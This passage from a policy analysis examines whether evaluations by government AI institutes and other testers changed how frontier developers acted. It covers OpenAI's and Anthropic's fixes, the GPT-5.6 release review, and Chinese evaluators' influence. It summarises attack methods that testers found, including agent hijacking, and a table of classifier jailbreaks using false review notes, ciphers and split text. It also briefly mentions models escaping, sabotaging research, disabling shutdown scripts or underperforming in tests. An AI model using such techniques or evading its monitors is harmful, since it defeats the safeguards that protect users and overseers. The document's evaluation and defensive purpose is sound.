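A different objection is that companies use a model internally before they release it. Delaney's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* puts this period at weeks for the most capable models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished safety testing one of its models only after it was in broad use inside the company. It had given the same answer about GPT-5, while xAI reported that outsiders finished testing Grok 4 before broad internal use.

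A test during internal use is still early enough to address misuse by the public, because a criminal can't use an unreleased model unless someone steals it or gives them access. The objection is much stronger for risks that come from the model itself. OpenAI acknowledges that a model with strong hacking skills and a tendency to escape or sabotage research could plausibly do so while the company is using it internally. A test scheduled around the launch date could miss that.

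OpenAI addresses the risks of internal use mainly by having another AI model review its internal coding agents' work and alert staff to suspicious actions. The Future of Life Institute wants the company to evaluate those risks before broad internal use begins. This seems right, because monitoring can only catch a problem once the model has started to cause it.

METR's pilot review of four companies' internal models ran from 16 February to 16 March, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and the dates didn't depend on any company's launch. A month-long review can still miss a model that a company starts using the day after it ends, and companies would have to let METR back in regularly to close that gap.

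## Who acts on findings made before release, and on findings made after?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described fixing weaknesses that CAISI or UK AISI reported to them. There is no documented case of an institute's test result delaying a launch. Chinese evaluators' findings about released models are harder to connect to particular decisions, although some of the evaluators' staff now have influential roles in standards bodies and international reports.

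A finding has a documented effect only if someone in a position to know, such as the developer, has stated that it led to a change. A citation isn't enough, because it shows only that somebody had heard of the work.

### Fixes at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies published accounts of their work with the institutes on 12 September 2025. The clearest case is in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which reports that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and other software on a person's behalf. In certain circumstances, an attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where they were logged in.

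CAISI first thought OpenAI's protections made the two flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an agent follows instructions that an attacker has slipped to it. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

This fix came after release. CAISI used its early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system was built, but it carried out its attacks on the released version.

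In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking the safeguards against biological misuse in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 before their release, and it continued through their launches in July and August. OpenAI gave it prototype safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations for misuse. OpenAI also turned off account bans for the testers. The two teams met about once a week, and they repeatedly went through the same cycle in which UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again.

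This testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to product fixes, and others led OpenAI to change how it enforced its policies or to retrain its classifiers, the programs that detect harmful content. One set of flaws let users enter or obtain malicious content without triggering moderation. OpenAI gave no dates for these fixes, so outsiders can't tell how many were in place when each product launched.

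The safeguards were stronger by the end, but UK AISI still found a universal attack. Doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, which would probably have got a real attacker banned. OpenAI also pointed out that some of the flaws would have been much harder to find without UK AISI's special access. An ordinary criminal could therefore have used fewer flaws than the number of reports suggests.

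Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks, and let them see the scores the classifiers assigned. The institutes tested these on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes five kinds of finding:

| What the government testers found | What Anthropic did |
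|---|---|
| A false note that a human had reviewed the text could get past the classifiers | Patched the flaw |
| A universal jailbreak could encode a harmful conversation to avoid detection | Restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack |
| Ciphers and swapped characters could disguise harmful requests | Improved its detection systems |
| Users could split harmful text into innocent-looking pieces | Made targeted changes to its filters |
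| An automated system could turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was using the result to improve its safeguards |

The second fix is the most substantial, because Anthropic redesigned part of its system instead of blocking only that attack. But the company didn't date any of the fixes or match them to an institute. It said the testers found vulnerabilities both before and after deployment, so some of the five may also have been found after release.

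The evidence for all of this comes mainly from the companies. NIST (2025) stated that the companies had made concrete security improvements as a result of CAISI's work, but referred readers to their own posts for details. The AI Security Institute did the same. Everyone involved benefits from reporting that the cooperation succeeded, but the accounts are specific, and a company has little reason to invent a flaw that let attackers hijack its product.

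All the fixes in these two accounts concern safeguards or product security. Neither company said it had made a model less capable or decided against a release because of an institute's findings.

### Has an institute's result delayed a launch?

GPT-5.6 is the best candidate for a case where a government acted on findings made before release. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to release the model first to a short list of trusted partners, with officials approving each customer's access. The request came out of conversations with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

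CAISI then ran the review. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer CAISI's questions, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company made "many changes" during the talks. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*).

CAISI may well have found something that led to one of those changes, but neither side has published a finding that shows this. CAISI's review also seems to have helped end the restriction, which the White House offices had asked for. The Commerce Department also lifted its limits on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reviewing national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). CAISI's role in that decision is unclear.

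In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks and limited employees' use of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had found its misuse classifiers "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture had evaluators inside Anthropic by then, and any of them might have contributed, but Amodei described the finding as the company's own and didn't attribute the delay to them or to the US or UK institute.

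Testing in general has affected launches. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Developers do much of this testing themselves, so these safeguards aren't evidence of the institutes' own influence.

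Outsiders can't easily check which test results would lead the US government to intervene. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but hadn't published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them.

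CAISI can currently only pass its findings to a company or to other officials. Amodei has suggested a law that would let it act on them itself by deciding when developers should pause training.

### Have Chinese findings changed any models?

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how hard it is to identify the cause of a change. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and from the practice environments used for reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. The company said it didn't want to release weights that advanced the "absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It supported the decision with an internal test, and the article doesn't mention an outside evaluator.

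Moonshot had other reasons to be careful. A week before the announcement, China had proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware. A week is far too short to filter the data and retrain a model of that size, so the proposal can't have prompted the work unless Moonshot knew about it much earlier. UK AISI and CAISI had published their warning about Kimi K3 three months before, so Moonshot would have had more time to respond to it. Moonshot may also have read the Chinese evaluators' reports on hacking. Any of these could have contributed, or the company could have been worried by its own results.

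Concordia AI has a more direct connection to DeepSeek, which commissioned Concordia's November 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. A week after the report came out, DeepSeek published its policy requiring separate approval for releasing weights. The timing suggests a link. DeepSeek probably started writing the 12-page policy before the report was published, but as the client it could have seen the findings earlier.

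Concordia AI also wrote its framework for open-weight models jointly with Z.ai, and the framework describes the staged release that Z.ai used for GLM-5.3. This is probably the clearest sign that Concordia AI has influenced a Chinese developer, though Z.ai may have planned to release the model that way anyway. Any influence here came from working with Z.ai and had little to do with publishing test results about released models.

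In its 2025 tests of coding models, CAICT found several weaknesses for developers to fix. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced prompt attacks, according to AI Safety in China. CAICT published the ratings without naming the models, so outsiders can't check whether the worst two improved.

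The one well-defined repair from the Chinese side was to an agent, not a model. Researchers from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University disclosed a vulnerability in the open-source agent OpenClaw and published a patch for it, AI Safety in China reported. They could patch it themselves because the code was public, whereas someone who finds a flaw in ChatGPT Agent has to wait for OpenAI to fix it.

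It is unclear whether any Western developer has changed a model because of a finding by Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI or Fudan. A company could read one of their reports and fix the problem without saying so. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts from September 2025 don't settle the question, because they were about cooperation with two governments and Chinese work was outside their scope. A citation in a company's model report wouldn't settle it either. The best evidence would be a developer crediting a Chinese group with a particular fix, as OpenAI credited CAISI.

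### Standards and rules in China

Evaluators are well represented in the bodies that write Chinese standards. People from Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT help lead TC260's working group on AI safety. This role lets them shape what companies have to test, which could matter more than any single report.

So far there is little sign of their test results in the standards. AI Safety in China reported that China's first national standards on AI security focused on current harms, not emerging frontier risks. TC260's priorities for 2026 include agent safety and safety guardrails, which are close to what the Laboratory tests. They also include data security, the grading of applications, and services that imitate people.

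Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework called for "establishing an AI safety assessment system", which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered one of its most notable recommendations. Version 3.0 warned about models that disable their shutdown scripts or underperform in tests. Chinese evaluators, Western researchers and AI developers all study both problems, so the warnings don't show whose work the drafters relied on.

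Research also may not feed directly into Chinese rules. Many academic debates about AI governance seem to have limited influence on policymaking, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

Chinese authorities act quickly on some findings about released software. On 5 February 2026, the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned of serious security risks in certain versions of the OpenClaw agent. In mid-March, the national cyber emergency team warned that web pages could carry hidden instructions that make the agent leak data. The Ministry of State Security issued guidance a week later, and TC260 drafted a guide to using the agent safely.

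China already has institutions for handling ordinary security flaws, including a database for reporting them and an emergency team to warn users. It's less clear who should respond if testers find that a model sometimes deceives its operators. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the central government to have explicit power to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies. This is only a proposal, but with that power, the government could make a formal decision in response to an alarming test result.

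### International reports

Chinese evaluators have some input into the best-known international assessment, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI is in its writing group, and two of its senior advisers, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are at Tsinghua University. China also nominated a member of the expert panel that reviewed the report.

The Western institutes and companies are more involved in the process. UK AISI staff served in the secretariat. The 18 companies listed as reviewers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but no Chinese developer.

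Ng's role gives Concordia AI a chance to bring Chinese evidence to the other authors' attention, but it doesn't show that any particular result affected their conclusions. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations. Even if they cited a finding prominently, several more steps would be needed before a government or company acted on it.

A second report came out of the World Internet Conference in November 2025. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led it, with contributions from around 40 experts. They complained that only a small group of countries takes part in cross-border safety tests of frontier models, and proposed shared testing platforms under the United Nations. The CAC, China's main AI regulator, organises the conference, so the proposal had a good chance of reaching officials. But AI Safety in China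 noted that the official accounts of the main sessions barely mentioned AI and didn't discuss AI safety.

### Is late access the reason?

Chinese evaluators may have less influence on developers because they test models too late, but the cases with known outcomes suggest there are other reasons too.

| Finding | When | Relationship with the developer | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI on OpenAI's biological safeguards | Before and after release | Close cooperation | Fixed flaws in several rounds |
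| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent | After release | Close cooperation | Fixed the flaws in one business day |
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3's hacking | After launch, before the weights | None known | Published the weights |
| Concordia AI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | After release | DeepSeek paid for the work | Published a policy a week later, link unclear |

CAISI's finding about an already released product led to the fastest known fix. The Kimi K3 assessment came before Moonshot published the model's weights, but Moonshot published them anyway. The assessment had placed Kimi K3 well behind the best American models, so Moonshot had little reason to change its plans. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that cooperation with the developer matters a lot.

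Testers with early access usually get other help too, such as private technical documents, contact with engineers and the chance to test a fix. UK AISI used all three with OpenAI, and it reported specific vulnerabilities that engineers could reproduce. A public ranking is harder to use. Alibaba can't tell from a hacking score of 0.190 what to change in Qwen3-Max, or whether it needs to change anything.

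Some Chinese findings gave developers no reason to postpone a launch or take other action. Shanghai AI Laboratory put no model in its red zone in July 2025. When researchers there and at two other institutions first published PACEbench, they concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real-world hacking.

Official priorities probably matter too. CAICT has acknowledged that Chinese evaluations focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions. It gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely in the near term. A Chinese developer that wants to stay on good terms with its regulator therefore has more reason to fix a politically sensitive answer than a tendency to resist shutdown. This may be changing. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported in its newsletter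 that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks.

Commercial incentives are harder to judge. Safety work takes staff and computing power, and a developer that releases its model's weights for download earns nothing directly from making them harder to misuse. Yet Moonshot accepted a lower score on its own hacking test while keeping the model's general coding skills, which are what most customers pay for.

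Language is a weak explanation for the lack of traceable effects in the West, because the Laboratory's reports and much of Concordia AI's work are available in English. Language could matter more for CAICT, whose results often reach English readers through summaries. Chinese officials have also had chances to hear about Concordia AI's work, since People's Daily and a Xinhua newspaper covered its risk platform.

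Like Concordia AI, CAISI and UK AISI can't order a company to fix anything, so a lack of formal authority can't explain the difference by itself. But the two institutes have governments behind them. After the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, the company had a strong reason to take CAISI's questions seriously. Concordia AI can't offer or threaten anything comparable.

Timing matters much more for open-weight models, because even a cooperative developer can't remove a flaw from copies people have already downloaded.

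### Freedom to publish

Testers who wait for release don't need permission to publish, and they can name any developer. Readers who can't fix the model can still act on the findings, for example by choosing a different model.

Others can also check the work when the results or the model's weights are public. Readers could spot the contradiction in Liu and colleagues' firewall results because both the text and the table were published. If CAISI made the same mistake in a private briefing, only the people briefed could catch it. Anyone with enough hardware can repeat a test of GLM-5.3's weights, but very few people could repeat UK AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off.

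The public knows about UK AISI's dozen or more reports to OpenAI only through OpenAI's own outline of them. Some secrecy was sensible, because details of an unpatched jailbreak would help attackers. Secrecy is harder to defend once the flaw is fixed, but the company still decides how much to reveal. Testers inside the companies may also face redactions, and UK AISI did not get early access to Mythos 5.1.

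Evaluators that are free to publish may still not be fully candid. CAICT chose to hide the names of the models it rated, and Concordia AI has to consider its relationships with DeepSeek and Z.ai.

An institute can both help a developer privately and publish results on its models. UK AISI helped OpenAI in private in 2025 and published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra in 2026. OpenAI concluded that ongoing cooperation can be deeper and more valuable than one-off pre-launch tests, so it may not want to end the relationship over an embarrassing report.

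CAISI's own government, rather than the developers, seems to be keeping it from publishing. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). CAISI still published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, so the order may have exempted Chinese models or taken effect later. Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

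Some critics worry that officials could alter or play down CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Supporters of the new arrangement think that working closely with the White House could bring CAISI more prominence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. CAISI may therefore gain influence over launches while the public learns less about its findings.
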